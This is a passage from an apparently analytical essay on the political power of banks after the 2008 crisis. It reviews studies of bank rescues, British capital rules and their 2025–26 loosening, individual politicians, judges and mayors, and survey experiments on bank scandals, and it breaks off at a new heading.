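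HSBC and the two American banks that objected most, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, were all healthy. By October 2008 British banks had lost about 45 per cent of their stock-market value on average, while HSBC had lost 14 per cent, JP Morgan 13 per cent and Wells Fargo 7 per cent. They differed much more in where they earned their money. HSBC made only about a fifth of its profits in Britain, less than it made in Hong Kong, while JP Morgan did three quarters of its business in the United States and Wells Fargo did all of it there.

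Barclays is a possible counterexample, because it relied heavily on the British market and still avoided state capital. However, it kept the state's offer open until HSBC had refused, and then raised the money from investors in the Gulf. Another objection is that Britain charged too much, asking for a dividend of 12 per cent when the United States asked for 5 per cent. Culpepper and Reinke reply that Barclays paid its private investors even more than the state was asking. The American government also took warrants, which let it buy shares later at their September 2008 price, so its capital cost a healthy bank more than the dividend alone.

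### Why lobbying predicts the opposite

The healthy American banks had to accept terms they didn't want and HSBC did not, which is the opposite of what we would expect if political connections had decided the terms. The American banks gave far more money to politicians, and records of phone calls show that they spoke to the Treasury more often. Paulson had run Goldman Sachs, one of the nine banks, and served in a Republican administration, while HSBC faced a Labour government.

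Lobbying in earlier years may have helped make the banks too big to fail, but that was true in both countries and would not obviously have protected only HSBC. The British Treasury had fewer people with experience of finance, but Culpepper and Reinke find no sign that this weakened it in negotiations. The government had brought in the financier Paul Myners and the former investment banker Shriti Vadera, who were both closely involved.

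This is also some of the clearest evidence against a purely constructivist explanation. The two governments agreed about what was wrong with the banks and wanted the same remedy, so different narratives cannot explain why only one of them got it. Ideas may explain more about why both bought shares at all. Paulson had told Congress that he would buy bad mortgage assets. He announced the switch to buying bank shares six days after Britain published its plan, though his officials had already been considering it.

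HSBC's refusal explains who took part in the British scheme better than it explains what the scheme cost. By 2013 American taxpayers had made $8–10 billion on the bank rescue, and British taxpayers stood to lose about $14 billion. The three American banks that had not needed capital paid a total of about $3 billion for the warrants. The same amount from HSBC would have covered about a fifth of the British loss. Most of the rest of the loss came from the condition of the two banks that Britain rescued. When the state sold its last shares in RBS in 2025, it had recovered about £10 billion less than it put in.

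Culpepper and Reinke also looked at France and Germany. The table gives their figures for the main banks that could have resisted and for costs up to 2012 or 2013.

| | Share of income earned at home | Lobbying strength | Did all large banks take part? | Result for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Wells Fargo 100%, JP Morgan 75% | High | Yes | Gain of $8–10 billion |
| **France** | Crédit Mutuel 94%, BNP Paribas 47% | High | Yes | Gain of $1 billion |
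| **Britain** | HSBC 22% | High | No | Loss of $14 billion |
| **Germany** | Deutsche Bank 27% | Medium | No | Loss of $55 billion |

In Germany, the head of Deutsche Bank, Josef Ackermann, wrecked the plan for a joint rescue by saying it would be a shame to need taxpayers' money. In France, even the healthiest large bank, Crédit Mutuel, had to take part. The comparison also helps to rule out the number of banks as an explanation, because a few large banks dominated lending in both Britain and France, but the two countries ended up in different groups. BNP Paribas earned more than half its income abroad and still took part, so the French evidence is not perfect. A good outside option may help only a bank that is confident it can manage without the state.

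### When banks do nothing

Cornelia Woll (2016) studied the same autumn and found a less deliberate kind of power. In *Politics in the Interest of Capital*, she argues that finance did best where the banks failed to organise. A government facing a banking collapse wants the banks to organise so that it can ask them to share the cost. Woll compares the situation to a game of chicken, in which two cars drive at each other and the first driver to swerve loses. If the banks make no joint offer, the government has to swerve and pay for the rescue alone, because it cannot let lending stop.

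Woll tests this on two pairs of similar countries. In France and Germany, firms depend on large banking systems for credit. The heads of the big French banks, who all worked in Paris, talked every day during the crisis. They designed a joint fund to raise money with state backing, and all of them accepted state capital. German commercial, cooperative and savings banks had separate associations and little wish to pay for one another's mistakes. By 2011 the French state had made €2.4 billion and the German state had lost €16.6 billion. This difference is much smaller than in Culpepper and Reinke's later figures, but still clear.

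Denmark and Ireland were small open economies whose housing bubbles had burst. Their governments had promised their banks support worth 256 per cent of annual output in Denmark and 328 per cent in Ireland. Danish banks already had a joint fund for failing banks, and they agreed to keep paying into it in return for state backing. The scheme dealt with nine bank failures, and by 2011 the Danish state had made a net gain of 0.3 per cent of annual output. Irish banks never acted as a group, and the Irish state lost 22.3 per cent of annual output.

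Denmark is Woll's best case, because the fund existed before the crisis, so it cannot be a result of the rescue. Ireland is weaker evidence. Its banks had made such bad property loans that they could hardly have paid for their own rescue, however well they organised. A loss for taxpayers also does not mean that banks gained. Shareholders in Anglo Irish Bank lost everything when the state took it over, and the main winners were its creditors.

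Ackermann's refusal serves as evidence both for Woll, who stresses the divisions among German banks, and for Culpepper and Reinke, who stress Deutsche Bank's income abroad. Germany had both conditions, so its case cannot show which explanation is right. The British case supports Culpepper and Reinke's explanation, the outside option. Britain had only five large independent banks left by the time of the rescue, which should have made them easy to organise, but HSBC still refused. But the outside option does not explain why the Danish and Irish rescues differed so much.

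### The warning about lending

The next argument was about how much capital banks should have. Capital is the money a bank gets from its shareholders, including the profits it keeps, and losses reduce this money first. If a bank has £100 of assets and £2.50 of capital, it can lose £2.50 before it owes more than it owns.

British banks had capital worth about 30 per cent of their assets in the nineteenth century. Bell and Hindmoor (2017) report in *Structural Power and the Politics of Bank Capital Regulation in the UK* that this share had fallen to 5.5 per cent by the late 1970s and to 2.5 per cent just before the crisis. Investors worried less about thin capital once the state insured deposits and lent to banks in trouble. The international Basel rules of 1988 were supposed to set a minimum, but they let banks count safer assets at less than their full value, and banks found many assets that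 qualified as safe.

After the crisis, nearly everyone agreed that banks had had too little capital. The banks did not dispute this, but they warned that raising it quickly would reduce lending and prolong the recession. The Institute of International Finance, which lobbies for large banks, estimated in 2010 that an increase of two percentage points would destroy nine million jobs in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 2015. The British Bankers' Association said that a bank could not hold more capital and lend the same amount. The banks were predicting Lindblom's recoil, and at first Peter Mandelson, the Labour business secretary, and George Osborne, who became the Conservative chancellor in 2010, expressed similar fears.

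Officials at the Bank of England answered that the warning confused capital with cash in a safe. Suppose a bank has £100 of loans, £3 of capital and £97 of debt, and a new rule requires £6 of capital. The bank can sell £3 of new shares and use the money to repay £3 of debt, and it still has £100 of loans. The banks replied that shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do. If shareholders want 10 per cent and lenders want 3 per cent, the change raises the yearly cost of funding the loans from £3.21 to £3.42, or about a fifth of a percentage point. The officials thought the increase would be smaller, because shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return. They added that bank debt was cheap partly because lenders expected the state to rescue any large bank that failed.

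The bank can also meet the rule by keeping its £3 of capital and cutting its loans to £50, so the warning had some basis. Between 2008 and 2015, British banks raised nearly £100 billion of capital and got rid of £1.4 trillion of assets outside their main business. But Bell and Hindmoor note that many of these assets were trading assets, not loans to firms.

By late 2011 the Bank's officials were attacking the warning openly, and one called it "intellectually dishonest". The Treasury minister responsible for banks adopted the Bank's view in 2012, and from about then the banks largely stopped repeating the warning. Between the end of 2011 and 2015, banks' best-quality capital rose from 7 per cent to more than 11 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, which count safer assets at less than full value. The 2015 level was about two percentage points higher than the international rules required.

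### Beliefs or powers?

Bell and Hindmoor use this history to argue that structural power works through policymakers' beliefs. A government that depends on bank lending will give way to the banks only if it thinks a rule will reduce lending. If officials stop believing this, the banks lose power even though the economy needs them as much as before. This is a limited claim, since Bell had already argued against treating ideas as independent of institutions, but it departs from Lindblom, who attributes structural power to the economy itself.

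The timing gives the claim some support. Most business investment still relied on bank loans in 2013, so the economy's dependence on banks had not changed much. Lending was also still shrinking when the rules began to tighten. Anyone who believed the banks' warning would have thought it a terrible time to raise capital requirements.

Culpepper has two objections. He and Reinke accept that politicians have to interpret a threat before it can affect them, but point out that researchers cannot observe what politicians think, whereas negotiations at least leave a record. In a 2015 article, he added that if banks have to persuade officials that a rule will hurt lending, structural power starts to look like lobbying, and the distinction between the two is no longer useful.

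Bell and Hindmoor answer the second objection by saying that the two kinds of power can work together and still be different. That seems right. An industry of little economic importance could also warn that a new rule would halve its output, and a minister might believe the warning without changing the rule. Banks can persuade ministers to change a rule because the economy needs the credit that banks threaten to withhold.

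The objection about evidence is more serious, because most of the evidence that officials changed their minds comes from speeches. An official who wanted tougher rules for some other reason would have given the same speeches. Some further evidence comes from an interview in which Andy Haldane, then the Bank's executive director for financial stability, told Bell and Hindmoor that the Bank had wanted a much higher minimum than the 2010 international deal set. But this also shows that the Bank's leaders wanted more capital before the British rules became much stricter.

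The Bank gained legal power after 2010. Until then a separate body, the Financial Services Authority, supervised British banks. The government abolished it and gave the Bank a new Financial Policy Committee, which began work in provisional form in February 2011 and received its full powers in April 2013. Ministers could not veto its decisions. The European Commission had proposed a ceiling on capital requirements, mainly because of France and Germany, whose banks would have found the full international rules hardest to meet. Britain held out in European negotiations until the other members agreed not to challenge higher British requirements.

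Ministers were slower to change their minds. In late 2011 Osborne was still warning against the "stability of the graveyard", and in 2013 the business secretary, Vince Cable, complained of a "capital Taliban" at the Bank. The rules became stricter anyway, which suggests that officials' beliefs mattered only once the law let officials act on them.

Bell and Hindmoor reply that the new powers themselves came from ideas, since the crisis had convinced ministers that divided supervision did not work. That is plausible, but this belief is separate from the one about capital and lending. A government can decide that one body should supervise banks without having any view on how issuing shares affects the price of loans.

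### Quiet and noisy politics

Public anger may also have weakened the banks. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of company takeover rules in Europe and Japan, Culpepper argues that business usually wins when voters pay little attention to an issue, which he calls quiet politics. Politicians then gain little by studying a technical subject and tend to rely on the managers who understand it. In noisy politics, when the public is paying attention, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and expertise and private access matter less.

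British bank regulation attracted much more public attention after 2008 than before. Banks had to compensate customers for insurance they should never have sold them. In 2012 the public learned that traders had been rigging Libor, an interest rate used in contracts around the world, and that HSBC had handled money for Mexican drug gangs. Parliament set up a commission on banking standards, which kept the banks in the news. Bell and Hindmoor think all this encouraged officials to resist the banks, though they admit it is hard to separate the effects of public anger and new ideas.

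Their account has some tension in it, because they also say that independence from politics made the new committee stronger. If public opinion could not reach the committee, it should not have had much effect there. A more consistent reading is that public anger affected ministers, who gave the committee its powers and would have looked foolish if they had sided with the banks in 2012.

Public attention does not always hurt business. In 2010 the Australian government proposed a new tax on mining profits, and the mining companies defeated it with an advertising campaign that warned about jobs and investment. Bell and Hindmoor attribute this partly to money and partly to the industry's good reputation. Australians tended to think of mining as the source of their prosperity, so they believed the warning. A British bank would have found it much harder to run the same campaign in 2012. Attention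 therefore seems to weaken business mainly when the public already distrusts it, which depends partly on whom people blame for the crisis. Attention also cannot remove a company's outside option. HSBC got what it wanted in the rescue of October 2008, even though the rescue was front-page news for weeks.

### Loosening the rules in 2025 and 2026

Britain's strict capital rules proved less permanent than Bell and Hindmoor thought. In December 2025 the Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the banking system from about 14 per cent of risk-weighted assets to about 13 per cent. The Structured Finance Association's *Bank of England Lowers Capital Requirements for U.K. Banks* (2025) called this the first such reduction since the financial crisis.

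The committee's reasons, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), were that some banks had become less important to the system and that new rules would measure risk better. It expected requirements to fall to about 13 per cent in any case when those rules took effect in 2027. Banks had also moved into assets that counted as safer, so the old benchmark already required about £60 billion less capital than it would have with the 2016 mix of assets. The committee admitted that 13 per cent was towards the lower end of the range that its own analysis and outside research estimated to be best for growth.

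In July 2026 the committee proposed to loosen the leverage ratio, a simpler rule that compares capital with assets without adjusting for risk. The proposal would lower the ratio required of large banks by about 0.2 percentage points. On 26 November it proposed to cut risk-based requirements for major banks by about half a percentage point, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). This cut would bring those requirements into line with the new benchmark. The Bank will consult on the proposal in 2027.

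These decisions test the claim about beliefs. If officials had tightened the rules because they stopped believing the banks' warning, one would expect them to loosen the rules only after they had come to believe it again. But they had not come to believe it again. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026), which announced the July proposals, said that capital had not been a material constraint on lending. Some respondents to the review expected banks to pass any capital they released to their shareholders, who had already received about £90 billion from them in the three years to December 2025.

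Officials had believed since 2015, when they chose 14 per cent, that capital slightly raises the price of borrowing and that other reforms had made bank failures less dangerous. Their views on better risk measurement were newer and may explain part of the change. The committee also thought that some of the leverage rules had become stricter by accident. But it is hard to argue that a revived fear of lost lending explains the loosening. In November the Bank did say that the cut would give banks more capacity to lend, but that is a weaker claim than saying they would lend more.

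Political pressure probably explains some of the change. On 28 October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, wrote to the Bank's governor that he expected the review to produce further proposals and that the rules had to be internationally competitive. His letter, in HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), came four weeks before the November announcement. It cannot have started that part of the review, because the committee had scheduled it in July. But it shows that ministers still tell the committee what they want, even though they cannot veto its decisions. The committee must also by law support the government's economic policy, as long as this does not conflict with financial stability.

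Other facts make a purely technical explanation less convincing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on the same day as the November proposals, warned that several financial risks had become more likely to occur together. The European Central Bank (2026), by contrast, kept its capital requirements for 2027 broadly stable.

Culpepper's argument about quiet politics fits this period better than Bell and Hindmoor's argument about beliefs. The scandals of 2012 are long past, and few voters are likely to follow a review of the "additional leverage ratio buffer". Confirming this would take a measure of public attention over the whole period, such as a count of newspaper articles about bank capital. Culpepper's argument would also have to explain why the banks have won so little. The new benchmark still requires best-quality capital of about 11 per cent of risk-weighted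 assets, compared with the 7 per cent that banks had at the end of 2011. The Bank has warned that going much lower would endanger stability and growth.

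## Studies of individual politicians, judges and mayors

British officials' beliefs about bank capital and their legal powers changed within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell which change tightened the rules. Comparing individuals can separate such causes better. Two members of the same party who vote on the same bill on the same day live under the same laws and face the same crisis, so neither the laws nor the crisis can explain why one votes yes and the other no. Researchers can often measure the remaining differences, such as how many voters in each member's district would benefit from the bill.

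Studies of individual politicians are the most direct answer to observational equivalence. A comparison of five governments may include only one case in which beliefs and interests pull in opposite directions, or none, while a legislature with hundreds of members includes many. For example, some conservatives who object to government rescues will represent districts full of people who need one. Occasionally researchers can run an even better test by changing what officials know without changing what they stand to gain.

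### French leaders and the shape of Europe

In the 1950s France and five neighbours gave some control over coal, steel and trade to institutions with powers of their own, which later grew into the European Union. Experts agree that this happened because France insisted, since most of its partners would have preferred a looser arrangement that included Britain. The usual explanation is that France needed to control Germany, protect weak industries and sell surplus food. Parsons (2002), in *Showing Ideas as Causes*, objects that French politicians and officials who shared these interests disagreed about which policies would serve them.

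French politicians and officials held three views. Supporters of a "community" wanted institutions that could bind France as well as Germany, even if Britain stayed out. "Confederalists" wanted broad but weak organisations led jointly with Britain. "Traditionalists" wanted alliances and deals between independent states. In 1950 the foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed the community approach for coal and steel. Hervé Alphand, a senior diplomat, supported him. Alphand's deputy, Olivier Wormser, worked with finance officials to move the talks to a looser organisation.

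Parsons finds the same split inside every party in the governing coalition and across the ministries, so a clash of personalities between two people is unlikely to explain it. He calls such disagreement cross-cutting, because it divides people whom party, office and economic interest would normally unite. If any of these had determined a person's view of Europe, colleagues who had it in common would have agreed. The method also requires evidence that people meant what they said and had no career reason to disagree. Parsons takes his evidence of their sincerity from archives, memoirs and interviews.

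The August 1954 vote on a proposed European army shows how deep the split went. The Socialists divided 50 to 53, the Radicals and their allies 41 to 44, and the conservative Independents 66 to 28. The plan guaranteed contracts for French aircraft makers, but the aircraft magnate Marcel Dassault, who sat in parliament, opposed it. Textile and steel firms, which stood to lose from the plan, campaigned against it, but several politicians who usually spoke for them supported it.

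Disagreement of this kind shows that interests had not determined what people wanted, but it does not show that anyone's ideas determined policy. Parsons therefore looks at how the three groups ranked the options.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Community** | Community | Confederal | Traditional |
| **Confederalists** | Confederal | Traditional | Community |
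| **Traditionalists** | Traditional | Confederal | Community |

If the groups are about equal in size, the community option loses two to one in a straight vote against either alternative. France adopted it anyway, because politicians who favoured it controlled foreign policy and could win votes by linking Europe to other issues. Schuman kept most of the French government out of the coal and steel negotiations, presented parliament with a finished treaty, and made concessions on colonial policy to secure votes.

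Guy Mollet, the Socialist prime minister, did something similar in 1957 with the treaty that created the European Economic Community (EEC). About fifty Socialists who had helped defeat the European army did not want to vote against their own leader, and at least twenty sceptics in the opposition supported him only because he opposed independence for Algeria. The treaty passed by 342 votes to 239. If those seventy had voted against it, it would have failed by 309 to 272.

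Parsons argues that these leaders had gained power for reasons unrelated to Europe, so their ideas did not just reflect what their supporters wanted. This is not quite true of Mollet. President René Coty chose him over a more popular ally partly because Mollet's views on Europe were similar to his own. However, this makes Coty's ideas part of the explanation, so it does not support the materialist argument.

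Parsons argues that economic and military pressures narrowed the options to three by ruling out isolation, and that leaders' ideas determined which of the three they chose. The choice had large material effects, including the common agricultural policy, which he thinks neither of the other options would have produced. He declines to say what percentage of the outcome ideas caused.

Parsons dates the point when ideas stopped mattering by looking at what happened when a leader with a different view took over. Charles de Gaulle, a traditionalist, said privately in 1957 that he would tear up the treaties once he returned to power, but he took office in 1958 and kept them. Parsons argues that he did so because the treaty had changed his situation, not because any French leader would have ended up with the EEC. The German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, made the EEC a condition of good relations,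 and it also kept the British out, which de Gaulle wanted. Without the 1957 treaty, France could hardly have obtained the same deal later, because Germany had accepted French terms only while the French economy was weak. In his account, leaders' ideas decided the matter until 1957, and the institution they had created then constrained a leader who disagreed with them.

This last step relies on guesses about what Europe would have been like without the EEC, and Andrew Moravcsik gives more weight to the interests of French farmers. The evidence from the early 1950s is stronger, but it supports a different claim from Hay's, because the community view was never widely accepted. Parsons knows of no sceptic whom the officials of the new coal and steel body converted, and in October 1950 only 9 per cent of French voters could identify the basic features of Schuman's plan. Mollet's team did win over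 the farmers' organisations, but by promising stable export contracts. The idea succeeded because a few people in the right positions already held it, and they used their office and some well-chosen favours to get it through.

### Congress and the mortgage crisis

*The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi 2009) measures both interests and beliefs in a study of two House of Representatives votes during the 2008 crisis. In July the House passed a housing bill that offered up to $300 billion of insurance for renegotiated mortgages, which helped borrowers who had fallen behind. In October it passed the $700 billion bank rescue.

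They measured voters' interests by the share of mortgages in default in each district, and the financial industry's influence by its average donations to each member. They measured ideology with a standard score that places members on a scale from liberal to conservative by their past votes. Almost every Democrat supported the housing bill, so they analyzed only the Republicans' votes on it, which split 45 to 149. Conservative and moderate Republicans were equally likely to represent districts with many defaults, so the effects of ideology and defaults are easy to separate.

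The table gives the coefficients from the basic models. Each coefficient is the change in the probability of a yes vote when its factor rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

| | Housing bill (Republicans) | Bank rescue (all members) |
|---|---|---|
| **Mortgage default rate** | 6.66. One more percentage point of defaults adds about 6.7 points of support. | 0.45. No clear effect. |
| **Financial industry donations (logarithm)** | 0.03. No clear effect. | 0.063. Doubling donations adds about 4 points. |
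| **Conservative ideology score** | −0.87. One standard deviation takes away about 16 points. | −0.32. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican takes away about 30 points. |

Republicans' votes on the housing bill closely followed their voters' interests, which supports the view that interests decide such votes. A one-standard-deviation increase in mortgage defaults made a Republican member 12.6 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, which fewer than a quarter of Republicans supported. Only the rise in defaults between 2005 and 2007 mattered, not their earlier level, and members' convictions are unlikely to have changed that quickly. Defaults on credit cards and car loans, which the bill did not cover, had no effect. Where Republican and Democratic voters in a district had clearly different default rates, Republican members responded to the Republican rate.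 The effect of mortgage defaults was more than twice as large in districts where the member had won the last election by less than four percentage points.

The evidence on donations is weaker, because donors may give to politicians who already agree with them. Mian and colleagues therefore looked at members who were about to retire and no longer needed campaign money. Past donations had almost no effect on their votes but a clear effect on the votes of members seeking re-election. We would expect this if money influenced votes, although the difference between the two groups is statistically fairly uncertain.

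The bank rescue is also a rare case where structural power can be seen at work. The House rejected it by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, and share prices fell steeply. Four days later 58 members switched from no to yes, and it passed. Those who switched tended to represent districts with more mortgage defaults and finance workers, while past donations made no clear difference. This looks very like Lindblom's automatic recoil, but the leaders had also added tax breaks and higher deposit insurance to the bill.

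The results on ideology support the other side. The ideology score had a large effect even after the researchers accounted for voters and donors, and it also changed how members responded to their voters. For a Republican of average views, a one-standard-deviation increase in defaults raised the chance of supporting the housing bill by 11 percentage points. The increase was 21 points for a more moderate Republican and close to zero for a more conservative one. Some members' beliefs were strong enough to make them ignore voters who were losing their homes. There was a similar pattern for donations and the bank rescue, but it was less robust.

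But these beliefs were much older than the crisis, so the rationalist critics would expect them to guide votes. Under Mukand and Rodrik's rule, the effect of such old beliefs would also count as an effect of interests. The score also comes from earlier votes, which members may have cast to please voters or donors. The researchers say they cannot tell whether conservative members were following their own convictions or those of the voters who elected them.

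The study could not have detected a crisis narrative that affected every member equally. Treasury Secretary Paulson was warning all of Congress that the financial system might collapse. If his warnings had made every member 20 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the coefficients in the table would be the same, because they measure only differences between members. Any comparison of people in the same crisis has this limitation, so the small role of new ideas in these results is partly a product of the method.

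### Judges who studied economics

Researchers can avoid that problem by comparing people who have taken a course with people who have not yet taken it. From 1976 the American law professor Henry Manne ran a two-week economics course for federal judges, and by 1990 forty per cent of them had attended. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2026) examined whether the course changed the judges' decisions.

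The course taught law and economics, an approach that assesses legal rules by their costs and benefits. Suppose a factory could have spent $100 to prevent an accident that had a 1 per cent chance of happening and would have cost $5,000. The expected loss was only $50, so on this approach the factory was not careless. Similarly, if a theft brings in $1,000 and the police catch one thief in ten, the penalty has to cost the thief more than $10,000 to make stealing unprofitable.

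Federal judges are good subjects for such a study because they have their jobs for life and gain nothing financially from how they rule. Ash and colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of judges on the same court who attended in other years. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course should not have received different kinds of cases. The main risk to the comparison is that judges signed up because they were already becoming keener on markets. The organisers accepted applicants in the order they applied and often had more applicants than places, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. Republican appointees were slightly more likely to attend at some point, but a judge's party did not predict when.

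After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled more often against the agencies that regulate labour and the environment, and sent more convicted criminals to prison. The Intercept (2018) quoted a draft in which the researchers called the increase in votes against the agencies "sharp and sudden". An increase that sudden fits an effect of the course better than a gradual change of outlook.

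The size of the effect is less certain. In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues reported that trained judges gave sentences 20 per cent, or ten months, longer after a 2005 Supreme Court ruling gave judges more discretion. But the course had ended years before the ruling, so the figure compares trained judges with others and could reflect differences between judges who chose to attend and those who did not. In the final version, the main measure is whether a judge imposed any prison sentence.

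The design also captures only short-run effects, because the judges who had not yet attended soon did. It leaves out judges who never attended, who were already following a different trend. When Ash and colleagues added these judges as a check, the effects on regulation and sentencing remained but the effect on economic language disappeared.

ProMarket's *Judges Who Use Economic Reasoning in Court Decisions* (2020) describes a separate study of district court cases involving federal regulators. Judges whose use of economics was one standard deviation above average were 12.9 percentage points more likely to rule for business. This is only a correlation, and the study found no effect of attending Manne's course, though its author lacked the data to investigate further. The evidence that the course itself changed rulings therefore comes from one careful study, and this smaller one does not support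 it.

Corporations and pro-business foundations largely funded the course. Manne recalled writing to eleven major corporations and stressing what the course might mean for antitrust, the law against monopolies. All eleven sent $10,000. He also invited liberal economists, but George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that they taught subjects where their politics hardly mattered.

This is the strongest example so far of interests working through ideas. The firms could not legally pay a judge to rule for them, but they could pay for an education that made such rulings more likely. A materialist can fairly say that the ideas reached the courts because business wanted them there, but the money had an effect only because the judges, including Democratic appointees, found the arguments convincing. Gratitude for a free stay at a beach hotel might explain some favouritism towards business, but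 not why the same judges sent more people to prison. No sponsor had an obvious interest in that, and criminal law was not a large part of the course.

The course's sponsors may not have got what they paid for. In their 2022 working paper, Ash and colleagues listed more lenient antitrust decisions among their main findings, but the summary of the final version no longer mentions them. If the course affected prison sentences more than antitrust decisions, its sponsors had limited control over how judges applied it.

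### Mayors and reminder letters

People who seek out an idea may already be inclined to act on it, and only random assignment can rule this out. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, used random assignment in Brazil, where mayors have real power over local policy. They randomly selected about half of the 1,818 mayors attending a convention in the capital and invited them to a 45-minute talk on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained that several experiments had found such letters effective.

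About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. They were younger and better educated than those who stayed away, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Comparing all the invited mayors with all the others avoids this problem, because chance decided who was invited. Dividing the difference between those groups by the share of invited mayors who came gives the effect on those who attended. For example, if the invited group ends up about 4 points more likely to use the letters, dividing by 0.38 implies that attending raised the chance by about 10 points.

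Hjort and colleagues surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later and found that attending had raised adoption of the letters by ten percentage points. This was an increase of about a third, since 32 per cent of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited used the letters. Mayors who could not run again responded as much as those who could, which makes an electoral motive unlikely.

The talk might have worked by reminding mayors that taxes were a problem, but they did not become more likely to adopt another common policy, financial rewards for paying on time. It is harder to rule out that they would have responded the same way to a recommendation without any evidence.

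In a separate experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, gave their views on programmes for young children and could then bid for the results of a real evaluation. They were willing to pay about $36 on average out of a budget the researchers gave them. Those who saw the results moved their estimates towards the findings, and did so more when the evaluation was large. About a quarter did not change their minds. On average, officials did not favour results that confirmed their existing views, although the test was not very precise.

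These experiments show that information can change policy while interests stay the same, but the change is modest. A mayor who wants more revenue learns of a cheap way to raise it, so the research serves as a road map in Goldstein and Keohane's sense. Nobody in the experiments had to reconsider what they wanted, unlike Blyth's manufacturer in 1931.

### Cheap policies and calm conditions

An idea faces a harder test when it has to overcome an organised industry. Reminder letters cost little and threaten no large firm. Manne's judges moved in a direction that most large firms presumably welcomed, and the bank rescue benefited the industry that had donated to the members who voted for it. Research by Azgad-Tromer and Talley is a partial exception. They found that after training in finance, utility regulators set prices closer to what standard financial theory recommends. Setting a price correctly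 can cost a utility money, but less is at stake than in deciding whether an industry may carry on its main business.

The French case is the best counterexample. Steel firms and the main employers' association opposed Schuman's coal and steel plan, and in 1956 business representatives voted unanimously to move the trade talks to a looser organisation, but they lost both times. Voters were paying little attention, which in Culpepper's account should have helped business, but it left Schuman and Mollet free to pursue their own plans.

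Most of the other decisions were made in ordinary conditions, and Blyth would expect ideas to matter more in a crisis. But officials in a crisis also have less time to learn anything new, and the firms affected have more reason to fight. Manne had his judges' undivided attention for two weeks, and the Brazilian mayors had more than a year to act on what they had heard. Congress passed the bank rescue two weeks after the first reports of it, and Mian and colleagues could measure only the beliefs its members already held.

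## Survey experiments on how the public responds to crisis narratives

All members of Congress heard Paulson's warnings in 2008, so comparing members could not show what effect the warnings had. A survey experiment avoids this problem by giving a narrative to some people and not others. Researchers might choose at random who reads a news story about a bank that cheated its customers, then ask everyone how strictly the government should regulate banks. Because the groups are random, as with the Brazilian mayors, the story caused the difference if people who read it want stricter rules than people who didn't, by more than chance would explain.

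Such experiments show a change in what people say a few minutes after reading a crisis narrative. Participants may forget the narrative by the next election, they might never have read it without being paid, and lawmakers may not care what they think. The control group also lives in the same country and may have heard the same narrative for years. If so, one more exposure will change little, however influential the narrative has been.

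The experiments therefore test one step in the constructivist argument, that crisis narratives can change public opinion. If narratives could not change minds even under these favourable conditions, they could hardly have changed policy through voters. Critics may still reply that voters don't decide the policy, even if narratives do change their minds.

### Bank scandals in six countries

In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee (2024) report an unusually large experiment of this kind. In early 2020 they surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, and went back to many of them twice that year with experiments. About 17,500 people took part in the first experiment.

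Most participants read a short article adapted from real coverage of a bank, such as Wells Fargo in the United States or Lloyds in Britain. Five versions described the same scandal. One gave only the facts, two added comments from a political party, one left-wing and one right-wing, and another followed a victim. The fifth blamed regulatory capture, in which regulators and politicians come to serve the banks they are supposed to control. The control group read ordinary business news about a retailer. Everyone then rated six statements, such as that bankers who endanger the economy by taking excessive risks should go to jail, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5.

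All five versions raised support for regulation, by 0.10 to 0.13 points, or 13 to 17 per cent of a standard deviation. A shift of that size would move someone from the median to about the 56th percentile. An upbeat article about the bank's chief executive had no clear effect.

The five versions worked about equally well. Taeku Lee, who organised political campaigns before becoming an academic, had expected the victim's story to work best. In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Lee suggested that many campaigners share this hunch and are mostly wrong.

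Later in 2020 the researchers repeated the test with a different bank and scandal in each country, using only the version about capture. The average effect across the six countries was 0.06 points, about half as large as before. The table shows where the articles had a statistically clear effect.

| | First experiment (five versions together) | Second experiment (new scandal, capture version) |
|---|---|---|
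| **Australia** | More support for regulation | More support (0.09) |
| **France** | More support | More support (0.10) |
| **Germany** | More support | No clear effect |
| **Switzerland** | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| **Britain** | No clear effect | More support (0.10) |
| **United States** | More support | No clear effect |

Culpepper and colleagues report the same results as before in four of the six countries, but one of the four is Switzerland, where the articles failed both times. Britain counts as a success because the capture version had also worked there in the first experiment. They attribute the German result to the particular article and the American one to the heated election campaign that autumn. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results. The safest reading is that scandal coverage slightly increases support for bank regulation on average, but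 nobody can be confident that a given scandal will do so in a given country.

The Swiss result may reflect how people felt about banks beforehand. On a scale from 1 to 9 for trust in big banks, the Swiss most often chose the midpoint, while the most common answer in the other five countries was 1. This fits the case of the Australian mining tax, where attention did not hurt an industry that the public liked.

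The Swiss case also makes it harder to infer changes in law from changes in opinion. According to CORDIS's final report on the research project, *Banks, Popular Backlash, and the Post-Crisis Politics of Financial Regulation*, the most significant reforms after 2008 came in the United States, Britain and Switzerland, the three countries where banks were reputed to be most powerful. This is hard to square with a simple theory of business power, but also with a theory of public outrage, because Switzerland was the country where the scandal articles had no effect. Swiss voters may have been angrier in 2008, when the state had just rescued UBS, than in 2020. Or the government may have tightened the rules because a small country could not afford to rescue such a large bank again.

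### Anger without a change of mind

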